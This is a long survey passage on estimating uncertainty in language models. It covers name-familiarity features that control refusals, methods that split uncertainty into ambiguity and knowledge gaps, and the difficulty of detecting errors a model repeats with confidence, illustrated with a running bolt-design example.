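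Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to look for features that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. They asked two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They scored each feature by the difference between how often it was active on known and unknown names, so a feature active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. They kept the features with the highest minimum score across the four categories, which excluded any that worked only for films or only for songs.

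The best features were in the middle layers. One was active on "LeBron James", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". Another was active on the made-up names "Wilson Brown", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

To find out whether these features affect behaviour, the researchers changed their strength while the model was running:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d$$

Here $x$ is the hidden state, $d$ is the feature's direction, and $\alpha$ sets how much of it to add. The unmodified chat version of Gemma 2 2B declined some of 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made it decline nearly all of them, while strengthening the "known" feature made it decline slightly fewer than the unmodified model did. The unmodified model declined a question about the non-existent player Wilson Brown, but it invented an answer when the "known" feature was strengthened. It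 declined a question about a famous player when the "unknown" feature was strengthened.

The added direction was about twice as large as the hidden state, so the result shows that the feature can control refusals, but not how much it matters in normal use. The researchers got better evidence by editing the model's weights so that no part of the network could write in the "unknown" direction. Refusals then fell sharply. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

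Ferrando and colleagues also traced part of the mechanism. Components called attention heads copy facts about a person from the name to the place where the answer begins. These heads paid less attention to unknown names, and strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced their attention to known names too. The sparse autoencoders were trained on the base model, before it was trained as an assistant, so the later training seems to have reused an existing way of recognising names to make the model decline to answer.

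Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar mechanism in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* quotes the researchers' explanation that the model declines questions by default, and that features that respond to something it knows suppress this refusal. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* describes a test with the made-up name Michael Batkin. Claude at first declined to answer a question about him, but invented facts when the researchers added internal signals of familiarity.

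The same thing can happen without any intervention. If the model recognises a name but has not learned the relevant fact, familiarity can suppress the refusal, so that the model makes up an answer. This could explain an invented clause number in the bolt answer. Many engineering texts mention the major design codes by name, so the model may treat a question about one as familiar even if it never learned the clause.

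Detecting that kind of error requires a signal about the specific question, not just the name. Ferrando and colleagues looked for one in the chat version of the older Gemma 2B, using only questions the model had answered. The best feature ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it was active on phrases about missing information, such as a statement that the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

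*Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a follow-up post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that steering recognition features also affected a false answer, in which the model, working in Arabic, placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. This suggests that the features reflect whether the model has something to recall, not whether what it recalls is true.

### Recognising an unfamiliar name without becoming more cautious

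Besides declining, another sensible response to an unfamiliar name is to give a less specific answer. Someone who doesn't know that the cyclist Allan Peiper was born in Victoria may be able to say that he was born in Australia. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, name this move after the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers are as informative as they can be without asserting what they don't know. In the bolt answer, the model would make this move by referring the engineer to the part of the code on fatigue without giving a clause number.

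Srinivas and colleagues tested whether models have, and use, the internal signals for such a retreat. They used the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were trained on The Pile, a public collection of text, so the researchers could search the training data for any name. They took about 4,500 facts about people, companies and products, and had another model invent replacement names with a similar background. In a sample, the median real name appeared between 112 and 1,989 times in the training data, depending on the type of fact, while the median invented name appeared at most twice.

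One probe read the hidden state at the end of a name and predicted whether the name was real or invented. Its AUROC was above 0.90 for models with more than 2 billion parameters. A second probe read the hidden state just before the model completed a sentence such as "Allan Peiper was born in", and predicted whether the completion would be specific or general. It was no better than chance in the early layers but accurate in the later ones.

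The first signal had little effect on how specific the models' completions were. The researchers used DeepSeek-R1 32B to classify completions from two of the models, after checking that it agreed with human judges on 87% of the specificity labels. Most completions were specific for both real and invented names, and the specific completions about invented people were almost always false.

An unlucky first word might have committed the models to a specific answer, so Srinivas and colleagues also compared the probabilities of complete phrases. The smallest models assigned general phrases, such as "his hometown" and "a region in his country", a higher probability than a wrong specific answer, but the larger models preferred the specific one. Giving more background about the person strengthened that preference.

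One weakness of this comparison is that few writers would say that someone "was born in a region in his country", so a model may give the phrase a low probability because it is unnatural rather than because it lacks detail. The first probe's task may also be easier than it seems, since names invented by a language model could share features other than their absence from the training data.

The Pythia models are base models, trained only to continue text, not to decline questions or give more general answers. In the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and in Claude 3.5 Haiku, recognizing a name does affect whether the model answers. The Pythia results therefore show that detecting an unfamiliar name does not by itself make a model cautious, but current assistants may behave differently. Srinivas and colleagues propose training or steering models to connect the two signals, but leave this to future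 work.

### How much internal activity adds to the text

If a model's text leaves out much of its uncertainty, hidden states should predict errors far better than the text does. Liang and colleagues tested this in November 2026 by measuring uncertainty at four points in the computation: the meanings of sampled answers, the token probabilities, the hidden state, and the update that each component of the network adds to the hidden state.

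They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, one base and one trained to follow instructions. The questions came from TriviaQA and PopQA, which are sets of short factual questions, and from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. The measurements of meaning came from the model's most likely answer and 20 further samples. The other three kinds came from a single pass over the most likely answer. The researchers then trained classifiers to predict whether that answer was correct, starting with the measurements of meaning and adding the other kinds one at a time. The table shows the AUROC for the two instruction-trained models.

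| Measurements available to the classifier | Qwen, TriviaQA | Qwen, PopQA | Llama, TriviaQA | Llama, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings of sampled answers | 0.871 | 0.922 | 0.882 | 0.893 |
| + token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.929 | 0.894 | 0.899 |
| + hidden state | 0.908 | 0.965 | 0.899 | 0.907 |
| + updates from each component | 0.910 | 0.960 | 0.900 | 0.913 |

Internal measurements improved the classifiers only slightly. Adding the hidden state raised the AUROC by 0.024 and 0.036 for Qwen and by less than 0.01 for Llama. On MMLU, all the internal measurements together added at most 0.011. The hidden state helped most with wrong answers that the model gave confidently, although every classifier did worse as the model's confidence rose.

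Liang and colleagues also looked for uncertainty that a model computes but that doesn't reach its output. They split the final hidden state into two parts, one that strongly influences the token probabilities and one that influences them weakly. The weak part predicted correctness well by itself, which is consistent with hidden uncertainty, but adding it to the strong part improved the prediction very little. Most of the weak part's information about correctness was therefore also in the strong part.

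These results apply to one kind of classifier, and a better one might extract more information. Established methods that need no labelled answers extracted less than this classifier did. One of them, INSIDE, measures how much the hidden states vary between sampled answers. On MMLU it did no better than chance, because the samples produced nearly identical states.

The table also doesn't show how well the hidden state would do without the 20 extra answers, since each row includes the measurements above it. That matters because a probe that reads the hidden state from one pass could be worth using even if it did only as well as the sampled answers, since it would save the computation of generating and comparing them.

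## The view that uncertainty should be separated by its cause

The scores described so far measure how much doubt there is about an answer, but an engineer also needs to know how to resolve it. Suppose a model splits its answers evenly between two clause numbers in a design code. The entropy is 0.69 nats, the same as if it split them evenly between a 12-millimetre and a 16-millimetre bolt because the prompt doesn't give the load. The engineer can settle the clause number by checking the code, but the bolt question requires giving the model the load.

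Random sampling also adds variation. A model that gives the right clause at temperature 0 may sometimes give a wrong one at temperature 1. The remedy is then to lower the temperature or take the most common of several answers, without a search or a question to the engineer.

Since a single uncertainty score can't show which response is appropriate, some researchers try to measure each cause separately. They disagree on how many causes there are. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) lists four: the input, the model's parameters, the token probabilities, and decoding, the procedure that picks the tokens.

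### Splitting the entropy in two

Most of these methods start from a formula for ensembles, which are groups of models trained for the same task. Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, give it in this form:

$$H(Y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\bigl[H(Y \mid x, \theta)\bigr] + I(Y; \theta \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $Y$ the answer and $\theta$ one model from the ensemble. The total, $H(Y \mid x)$, is the entropy of the models' pooled answers. It equals the average of the models' individual entropies plus the mutual information $I$, which measures the disagreement between the models. The table applies the formula to two models that choose between clause 6 and clause 9.

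| Case | Total | Average within each model | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One is certain of clause 6, the other of clause 9 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| One puts 90% on clause 6, the other 90% on clause 9 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| Both put 50% on each clause | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

Researchers usually interpret disagreement between models as a sign of a knowledge gap, because models with enough training data would agree. They treat the entropy within each model as inherent uncertainty.

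Training several versions of a large language model is expensive, and users of a commercial model can't do it at all. Ahdritz and colleagues avoided the problem by using a larger model as a reference. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, varied the question instead. A model writes several clarifications $C$, each of which settles what the question means, and the target model answers every clarified version. The formula stays the same, with $C$ in place of $\theta$:

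$$H(Y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{C}\bigl[H(Y \mid x, C)\bigr] + I(Y; C \mid x)$$

But the labels are swapped. Suppose the model is certain of the 12-millimetre bolt when one clarification specifies a light load, and of the 16-millimetre bolt when the other specifies a heavy load. The arithmetic is the same as for the two models that were certain of different clauses, but the 0.693 nats of disagreement now count as ambiguity. Any entropy that remains within a clarified question counts as a knowledge gap.

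Hou and colleagues acknowledge that calling the remainder a knowledge gap departs from the traditional definition. That label also assumes that ambiguity is the only source of inherent uncertainty. If an engineer asks for one suitable thread lubricant, the question is clear but has many valid answers, and the method would count the variety in answers as a knowledge gap. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) uses the same formula but treats the remainder as irreducible, which is nearly the opposite label. It adds a way to divide the ambiguity among the parts of the prompt, so that a user can see which part to clarify.

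### Spectral uncertainty

Hou and colleagues sort answers into groups, so two answers either match or differ. Spectral uncertainty, a four-step method from Walha and colleagues, keeps the clarifications but grades how similar the answers are.

1. **Clarify.** GPT-4o writes up to ten clarifications. For "Who's won the most World Series in baseball?", one might ask about teams and another about players.
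2. **Sample.** The target model answers each clarified question ten times.
3. **Compare.** A separate network converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the method computes the similarity of every pair.
4. **Split.** The method computes the von Neumann entropy, which kernel language entropy also uses, for all the answers together and for the answers to each clarification. The average over the clarifications is the knowledge gap, and the rest of the total is ambiguity.

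If every answer about teams is the New York Yankees and every answer about players is Yogi Berra, the answers don't vary within either reading, so all the uncertainty counts as ambiguity. Like kernel language entropy, the method underestimates the total uncertainty if it rates two conflicting bolt sizes as similar.

Walha and colleagues tested whether the ambiguity score could identify questions that people had labelled ambiguous. They used 200 real questions from AmbigQA and artificial instructions from AmbigInst. The table gives the AUROC for two target models.

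| Method | AmbigQA, Phi-4 | AmbigQA, Llama 4 Maverick | AmbigInst, Phi-4 | AmbigInst, Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.533 | 0.461 | 0.606 | 0.559 |
| Clarifications with grouped answers | 0.635 | 0.595 | 0.717 | 0.697 |
| Spectral uncertainty | 0.692 | 0.604 | 0.864 | 0.860 |

Semantic entropy was close to chance on the real questions, which supports the complaint that an undivided score doesn't reveal ambiguity. But spectral uncertainty reached only 0.604 on the same questions with the larger model. A system that relied on it would either miss many ambiguous questions or ask users to clarify many clear ones.

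The total score predicted wrong answers well. On TriviaQA with Phi-4, its AUROC was 0.919, compared with 0.847 for semantic entropy, but it could use up to 100 answers per question and semantic entropy only ten. The experiments tested the ambiguity score and the total score, but did not separately test the knowledge-gap score, which an engineer would use to decide whether to consult the design code.

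### Ambiguity, knowledge gaps and decoding randomness

In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) treat sampling noise as a third cause of uncertainty. They vary one thing at a time, collect five answers, and compute their semantic entropy.

- **Input ambiguity:** the model answers five paraphrases of the question. A high score suggests asking for clarification.
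- **Knowledge gaps:** five versions of the model, fine-tuned with different random seeds, each answer the original question. A high score suggests a search or more training data.
- **Decoding randomness:** one model answers the same question five times with random sampling. A high score suggests changing the sampling settings.

Decoding randomness affected Gemma 3 27B's answers to a question about who voiced Gomez in a cartoon version of *The Addams Family*. The model consistently gave the right answer, John Astin, when it always took the most probable token, but sometimes named Ted Cassidy when it sampled at random.

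The researchers checked how well each score predicted wrong answers on TriviaQA and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives the AUROC.

| What varies | TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B | TriviaQA, Gemma 3 27B | GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | GSM8K, Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the question | 0.705 | 0.761 | 0.518 | 0.334 |
| Version of the model | 0.499 | 0.498 | 0.598 | 0.500 |
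| Random draw | 0.731 | 0.636 | 0.533 | 0.383 |

The knowledge-gap score was no better than chance on TriviaQA, although trivia questions mostly test knowledge. The five versions may have been too similar, since they shared a base model and training examples and differed only in one light round of fine-tuning.

The other two scores don't quite measure what their names suggest. The ambiguity score measures sensitivity to wording. Every paraphrase of "Which bolt should I use?" leaves out the load, so a model that always assumed a light load would score zero. A model that is guessing a clause number also gives varied answers under random sampling, which is why semantic entropy works. Lowering the temperature would hide such a guess without correcting it.

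Taparia and colleagues accept that the causes overlap, and they present the three scores as a diagnosis, not as parts that add up to a total.

### Asking a second model to explain the disagreement

The text of the answers can also show why they differ. Asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, a model sometimes names Arthur Meighen, adding that he took office in July, and sometimes Robert Borden, adding that he served until July. The answers differ because "in 1920" is ambiguous, not because the model lacks the facts.

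*Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (Nan, He and colleagues, 2025) automated this kind of reading. The target model answers each question ten times. If the entropy of the answers exceeds a threshold, a second model (usually OpenAI's o1-mini) reads them and attributes the disagreement to ambiguity, a knowledge gap or both. If knowledge is missing, it also identifies the missing fact. In one example, the target model's answers gave two different accounts of the energy changes in a flashlight, and the diagnosis was that some of them did not account for the chemical energy stored in a battery.

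To check the diagnoses, the researchers clarified every question and measured how far the entropy fell. For Llama 3 8B on AmbigQA, it fell by 37% for questions diagnosed as ambiguous, 28% for those with both problems and 24% for those with knowledge gaps. This is the expected order, and it also held for GPT-3.5 Turbo and on a second dataset, but the differences are modest. Part of each fall may also be a statistical effect, because the researchers selected questions whose first ten answers happened to vary a lot, and a second set of ten would probably vary less even if the question stayed the same.

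To test the named facts on difficult physics and chemistry questions, they searched the web for each missing fact, added a short passage about it to the prompt and asked again. GPT-4o's accuracy on the high-uncertainty physics questions rose from 30% to 72%, while Llama 3 8B's rose only from 28% to 35%. The baseline had no passage at all, so these results don't show how much of the gain depended on naming the right fact. A search based on the question itself might also have helped. In a sample of 40 questions, 23 answers were still wrong with the passage, mostly because of faulty logic or calculation.

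For the bolt answer, a diagnosis such as "the answers disagree about which clause covers fatigue" would be more useful than an entropy of 0.80, because the engineer would know what to look up.

### Six classes of knowledge

*Decoding Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Fang and Tang, 2025) divides knowledge by its results rather than by the cause of uncertainty. Its framework, K-(CSA)², sorts questions, such as which planet is the largest in the solar system, into six classes by the correctness and consistency of the model's answers. The model answers each question seven times, once by always taking the most probable token and six times with random sampling.

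| Class | Most probable answer | Six sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Jupiter | All Jupiter |
| Maybe known | Jupiter | Not all Jupiter |
| Weakly known | Saturn | Jupiter at least once |
| Unconfident unknown | Saturn | All wrong and scattered |
| May-confident unknown | Saturn | All wrong, with some repetition |
| Confident unknown | Saturn | All Saturn |

A category score summarises the results:

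$$\text{Category score} = \sum_{i=1}^{6} (7-i)\, r_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the share of questions in class $i$, counting down the table. Suppose two models each have half their questions in the "highly known" class. The first model's other questions are all confident unknowns, so its score is 3.5. The second model's are all unconfident unknowns, so its score is 4.5. Both models have 50% accuracy, but the second model's errors are easier to notice.

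Fang and Tang tested seven models on 3,000 questions and concluded that stronger models are more assertive whether or not they are right. Confident unknowns made up 7% of the questions for the least accurate model, Qwen2 0.5B, and 12% for the most accurate, GPT-3.5. However, Mistral 7B was more accurate than Llama 3 8B but had fewer confident unknowns (7% compared with 13%).

They also repeated the test with the relevant fact in the prompt, which is what a successful search would provide. Without the fact, no model had more than 25% of the questions in the "highly known" class. With it, the best model had 70%, but some confident errors remained.

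A question counts as known if even one of seven answers is right, so a model can get credit for guessing. If it picks at random among five plausible clauses, six sampled answers will include the right one 74% of the time. Sorting also requires the correct answers, so the framework is suited to auditing a model in advance but can't classify the answer to a new question.

### How the cause changes ordinary scores

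*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) describes an experiment on what happens to ordinary uncertainty scores when the cause of the uncertainty changes. The researchers used GPT-5 to draft three versions of 539 questions, and people checked each one. The first version has a single right answer, so only a lack of knowledge should cause uncertainty. The second accepts any of several answers, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out a necessary detail, and only a request for clarification counts as correct.

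They applied 16 scores to five models, including Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1. Their main measure is the prediction rejection ratio, which shows how much the remaining answers improve when a system discards those with the worst scores. The ratio is 0 if the score does no better than discarding at random and 1 if the score ranks the answers perfectly. The table gives averages over the five models for four of the scores. Semantic density combines token probabilities with the similarity between answers.

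| Score | One right answer | Several valid answers | One right answer, mixed with ambiguous questions | All three versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |

On average, all 16 scores did worse when anything besides missing knowledge caused uncertainty. When a question has several valid answers, uncertainty looks too high. If $N$ answers are equally good, each gets a probability of $1/N$, and the uncertainty is $\ln N$. A model that knew four suitable bolts for a joint would have an uncertainty of 1.39 nats, although any of its answers would be right.

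Ambiguity makes uncertainty look too low. The models almost never asked for clarification unprompted. They usually chose one reading and answered consistently, so ambiguous questions had lower uncertainty than questions the models simply got wrong. In a small test of the newer reasoning models GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, limited to methods that need only text, scores also got worse as the researchers added causes of uncertainty.

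This result is a problem for diagnosis by a second model, because Nan and colleagues examine only questions with high entropy. If the target model assumes a light load every time without saying so, the question never reaches the second model. Methods that write out clarifications can still detect this assumption, because they make the model answer for a heavy load too.

### Whether models can name the cause themselves

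*Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can distinguish uncertainty caused by the question from uncertainty caused by the limits of their own knowledge. Its benchmark, UA-Bench, contains more than 3,500 questions from six datasets. A model must either answer each question or label it "Data Uncertain" if it is ambiguous or lacks information, or "Model Uncertain" if it is clear but beyond the model's ability. The questions that should be labelled "Model Uncertain" differ between models, because the label applies to the answerable questions that a given model fails to answer correctly.

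The researchers tested 18 models and computed an F1 score for each label. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of assigned labels that are correct) and recall (the share of questions that should get the label and do). They adjusted the score so that unanswerable questions and failed answerable ones count equally. The table shows selected results in per cent.

| Model | Data Uncertain, knowledge | Model Uncertain, knowledge | Data Uncertain, mathematics | Model Uncertain, mathematics |
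|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.2 | 66.6 | 82.3 | 80.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.2 | 67.4 | 82.5 | 86.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.0 | 29.0 | 57.6 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-235B, ordinary version | 73.2 | 53.2 | 70.4 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 67.9 | 40.5 | 68.1 | 0.0 |

A model that answered "Data Uncertain" to everything would have a recall of 100% and an adjusted precision of 50%, for an F1 of 66.7%, and several models barely exceeded that. Such a model would score zero on the other label, though, so GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 did show some ability to tell the causes apart.

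Accuracy was a poor guide to this ability. Gemini 3 Flash answered the most questions correctly in both subjects but rarely identified its own knowledge gaps. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B was slightly more accurate in mathematics than the ordinary version, but it never correctly attributed a failure to itself. Ren and colleagues suggest that training for reasoning may lead models to treat every problem as solvable.

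Models that didn't know an answer often mistakenly called the question vague. They did this, for example, when asked which joke phrase someone had removed from Wikipedia's page on dragons on a leap day before 2008. An engineer who asked a clear question about a clause number might likewise get an unnecessary request for clarification.

Training helped two small models, which the researchers rewarded for correct answers and correct labels on 5,000 mathematics problems. Some of the problems had been rewritten to be too hard or to lack a condition. Qwen3-8B's "Model Uncertain" score rose from 18.7% to 60.8% in mathematics and from 35.6% to 54.1% on knowledge questions, which were not part of the training. Its accuracy hardly changed.

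"Data Uncertain" also covers questions that no clarification could settle, such as what people born deaf hear when they think. The benchmark leaves out questions with both problems, such as the bolt question, where the engineer hasn't stated the load and the model hasn't learned the clause.

### The dispute over the two-way split

*Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) argues that the distinction between knowledge gaps and inherent uncertainty is flawed because its definitions contradict each other even in simple cases. Suppose training has ruled out all but two models, which predict opposite answers with certainty. The knowledge gap is as large as possible if it is defined by how much the models disagree, but almost zero if it is defined by how many models remain. Under a third definition, based on how far a question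 lies from the training data, the example doesn't contain enough information to determine the gap.

The estimates are also hard to separate in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite tests of a range of older methods, including ensembles of image classifiers, in which the rank correlation between the two estimates was between 0.8 and 0.999. With correlations this high, users can't rely on the estimates to choose a remedy.

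Kirchhof and colleagues' main argument concerns systems that can ask questions and search. Uncertainty about the load becomes reducible when the model can ask the engineer, irreducible if the engineer doesn't know either, and reducible again if someone thinks of measuring the load. They take this point from Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who concluded in the engineering literature in 2009 that the labels only indicate which uncertainties a modeller intends to reduce.

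Kirchhof and colleagues propose that a model explain which answers are possible, why it can't choose between them, and what information would help. They concede that numbers work better when another program has to act on the result, and that the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" remain useful for choosing training data.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) keeps the distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty because they call for different responses. It also warns that the boundary is less clear for agents, which face additional sources of uncertainty, such as noisy observations. This unclear boundary is therefore a reason to avoid fixed labels more than a reason to stop separating the causes. For example, an engineer who learns that the load is missing can act on that without deciding whether it is a knowledge gap.

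### Asking what information would reduce the uncertainty

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, propose to define a knowledge gap by what someone can do about it. They use an older statistical framework, Bayesian modelling of experiments, in which an experiment is anything that yields information, such as a question to the user or a search. Uncertainty is epistemic if an available experiment would reduce it. The expected reduction is

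$$I(Y; C \mid x) = H(Y \mid x) - \mathbb{E}_{C}\bigl[H(Y \mid x, C)\bigr]$$

where $C$ is the information that the experiment returns. This is the disagreement term from Hou and colleagues, whom Nguyen-Hien and colleagues criticise for calling it aleatoric, and so irreducible, while proposing to reduce it by asking the user.

Suppose the engineer wants both a bolt size and a clause number. The model gives equal probability to two sizes, because the right one depends on the load, and puts probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on three clauses. If the two answers are independent, the total entropy is 0.69 + 0.80 = 1.49 nats. Asking for the load would remove 0.69 nats, and looking up the clause in the code would remove 0.80. Drawing another answer from the same model wouldn't reduce the entropy, because it wouldn't change the probabilities.

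The calculation ranks the code above the load, but the engineer might reasonably do the opposite, since a bolt that is too small could break, while a wrong clause number might only waste some time. Expected information gain doesn't account for how serious an error would be or how hard the information is to get.

It can also undervalue facts that matter only in combination. Suppose a bolt and a nut each have either a metric or an imperial thread, with even odds, and the engineer asks whether they fit. Learning the type of one still leaves the odds even, so each question seems worthless on its own, but the two answers together determine whether the parts fit. This example shows that the gains from independent sources need not be additive, although Nguyen-Hien and colleagues state that they are.

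The researchers acknowledge other difficulties. Someone has to list the possible sources of uncertainty in advance, and the model has to simulate what the user or a document might say, which it may do badly. A Bayesian analysis also needs starting probabilities, which are hard to justify for matters outside the model's knowledge.

The expected gain cannot exceed the initial entropy. If a model gives the same wrong clause number in every answer, that entropy and all its components are zero, so the calculation would assign no value to consulting the code.

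## Whether any score can detect errors the model repeats with confidence

Suppose a model has learned a wrong clause number from its training data. Its answers will agree with each other, its stated confidence may be high, and it will probably recall the number in the same way as a true fact. Ten identical wrong answers form one group with a share of 1, so their semantic entropy is −ln 1 = 0, the same as for ten correct answers. *Semantic Energy* traces the problem to the probabilities used to calculate entropy, which compare an answer only with the model's other possible answers.

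For some facts, no score computed from the model alone can detect an error. If all the training text places the fatigue check in clause 9, the model will be the same whether the code has it in clause 9 or clause 6. Any probe's output or stated percentage will also be the same, so it can't show which clause is right.

This argument doesn't cover every confident error. A false fact may conflict with something else the model learned, such as that clause 9 is about corrosion. The model may also have learned from earlier corrections that it is often wrong about clause numbers. How well a score can detect confident errors therefore depends on how often the model has also learned something that counts against them.

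### How often models repeat their errors

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, called an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's wrong most probable answer. They counted these errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. On SciQ, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than small models did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

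The researchers then tested how well common scores separate right answers from each kind of error. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Score | Repeated errors, SciQ | Varying errors, SciQ | Repeated errors, TriviaQA | Varying errors, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| P(True) | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
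| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.93 |

Semantic entropy was almost bound to miss these errors, because it measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies, and the researchers picked wrong answers that never varied. The results for the other scores are more informative. Every score did worse on repeated errors, but the probes stayed well above chance, so some of these errors can be detected from the model's internal activations.

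Stated confidence may also detect some errors that a model repeats. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested two models on 100 trivia questions in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. All three extra samples supported the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. Stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94, compared with 0.77 and 0.79 for agreement among samples. These figures are very imprecise because the models made only 17 errors in total.

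Repeated errors can be much more common on hard questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) includes a set of results on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Agreement was about 0.8 or higher for 77% of these results, and 48% of those high-agreement answers were wrong.

### What models learn when they predict their own accuracy

Training a model on its own mistakes might teach it to recognise the ones it repeats. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) examines what models learn from such training. The researchers tested ten small open models, including versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral, on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. The models answered without reasoning first, so the researchers could read the probability of each option directly.

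They defined a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gave to the correct option. Consistency measured how concentrated the probabilities were, regardless of which option was correct:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln M}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the probabilities and $M$ is the number of options. If a model puts 97% on one wrong option out of four and 1% on each of the other three, its accuracy is 0.01 and its consistency is 0.88. A score that detects confident errors should be low for this question.

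The researchers trained each model, together with a linear probe on its final layer, to predict the model's accuracy before it answered. They held out whole topics for testing. Before training, the percentages the models stated correlated with their accuracy at only 0.04. After training, the probe's predictions correlated with accuracy on the held-out topics at 0.73.

In science and medicine, the predictions followed consistency more closely than accuracy, so the gain in self-knowledge may be smaller than it appears. For Qwen3.5-9B on new medical topics, the predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model predicted high accuracy for many questions on which it reliably chose a wrong option. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate expected from random guessing, although its true accuracy on many questions was close to zero.

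In arithmetic, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions instead correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The test questions were easy multiplication, and the training data included harder multiplication as well as easy addition and subtraction, so the test questions were very similar to the training questions. When models trained on arithmetic predicted their accuracy in science or medicine, their predictions again followed consistency.

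Yax and colleagues also measured the distance in meaning between each of 38,581 test questions and the nearest training questions. The greater the distance, the more closely the predictions followed consistency instead of accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49. Part of this correlation may reflect differences between subject areas, since arithmetic questions are unusually alike.

The order of learning supports the same explanation. In science and medicine, the models learned to follow consistency early in training. They later learned almost perfectly how accurate they were on individual training questions, but this did not carry over to new topics. Yax and colleagues compare this later learning to that of an outside observer who studies someone's past results.

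A probe on the last layer could simply have been reading the answer probabilities, so the researchers repeated the experiment with the probe in the middle of the network. Its predictions still followed consistency, but most of the advantage for accuracy in arithmetic disappeared.

The study tested small models answering multiple-choice questions without reasoning, so larger models might learn more. But its results suggest that training a model on general engineering questions would not teach it which of the clause numbers it repeats are wrong, though training it on checked clause numbers from the same code might.

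### Recall that looks the same for true and false answers

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, propose that some errors are hard to detect from a model's internal states because the model produces them the same way it produces correct answers, by recalling what it learned about the subject. For example, Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in training text, and a model can use this association to state correctly that he studied there or wrongly that he was born there. When a model instead invents a birthplace for someone it knows nothing about, the answer has little connection to the name.

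The researchers asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B for people's parents, spouses and birth dates. To test whether a wrong answer relied on the name, they blocked the flow of information from the name to the point where the model generates the answer. They classed an error as associated if blocking changed the output probabilities more than it did for the average correct answer, and as unassociated otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

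The table shows how well different signals separated Llama's correct answers from each kind of error, as AUROC.

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Agreement between five samples | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the hidden state at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on the hidden state before the answer | 0.69 | 0.93 |

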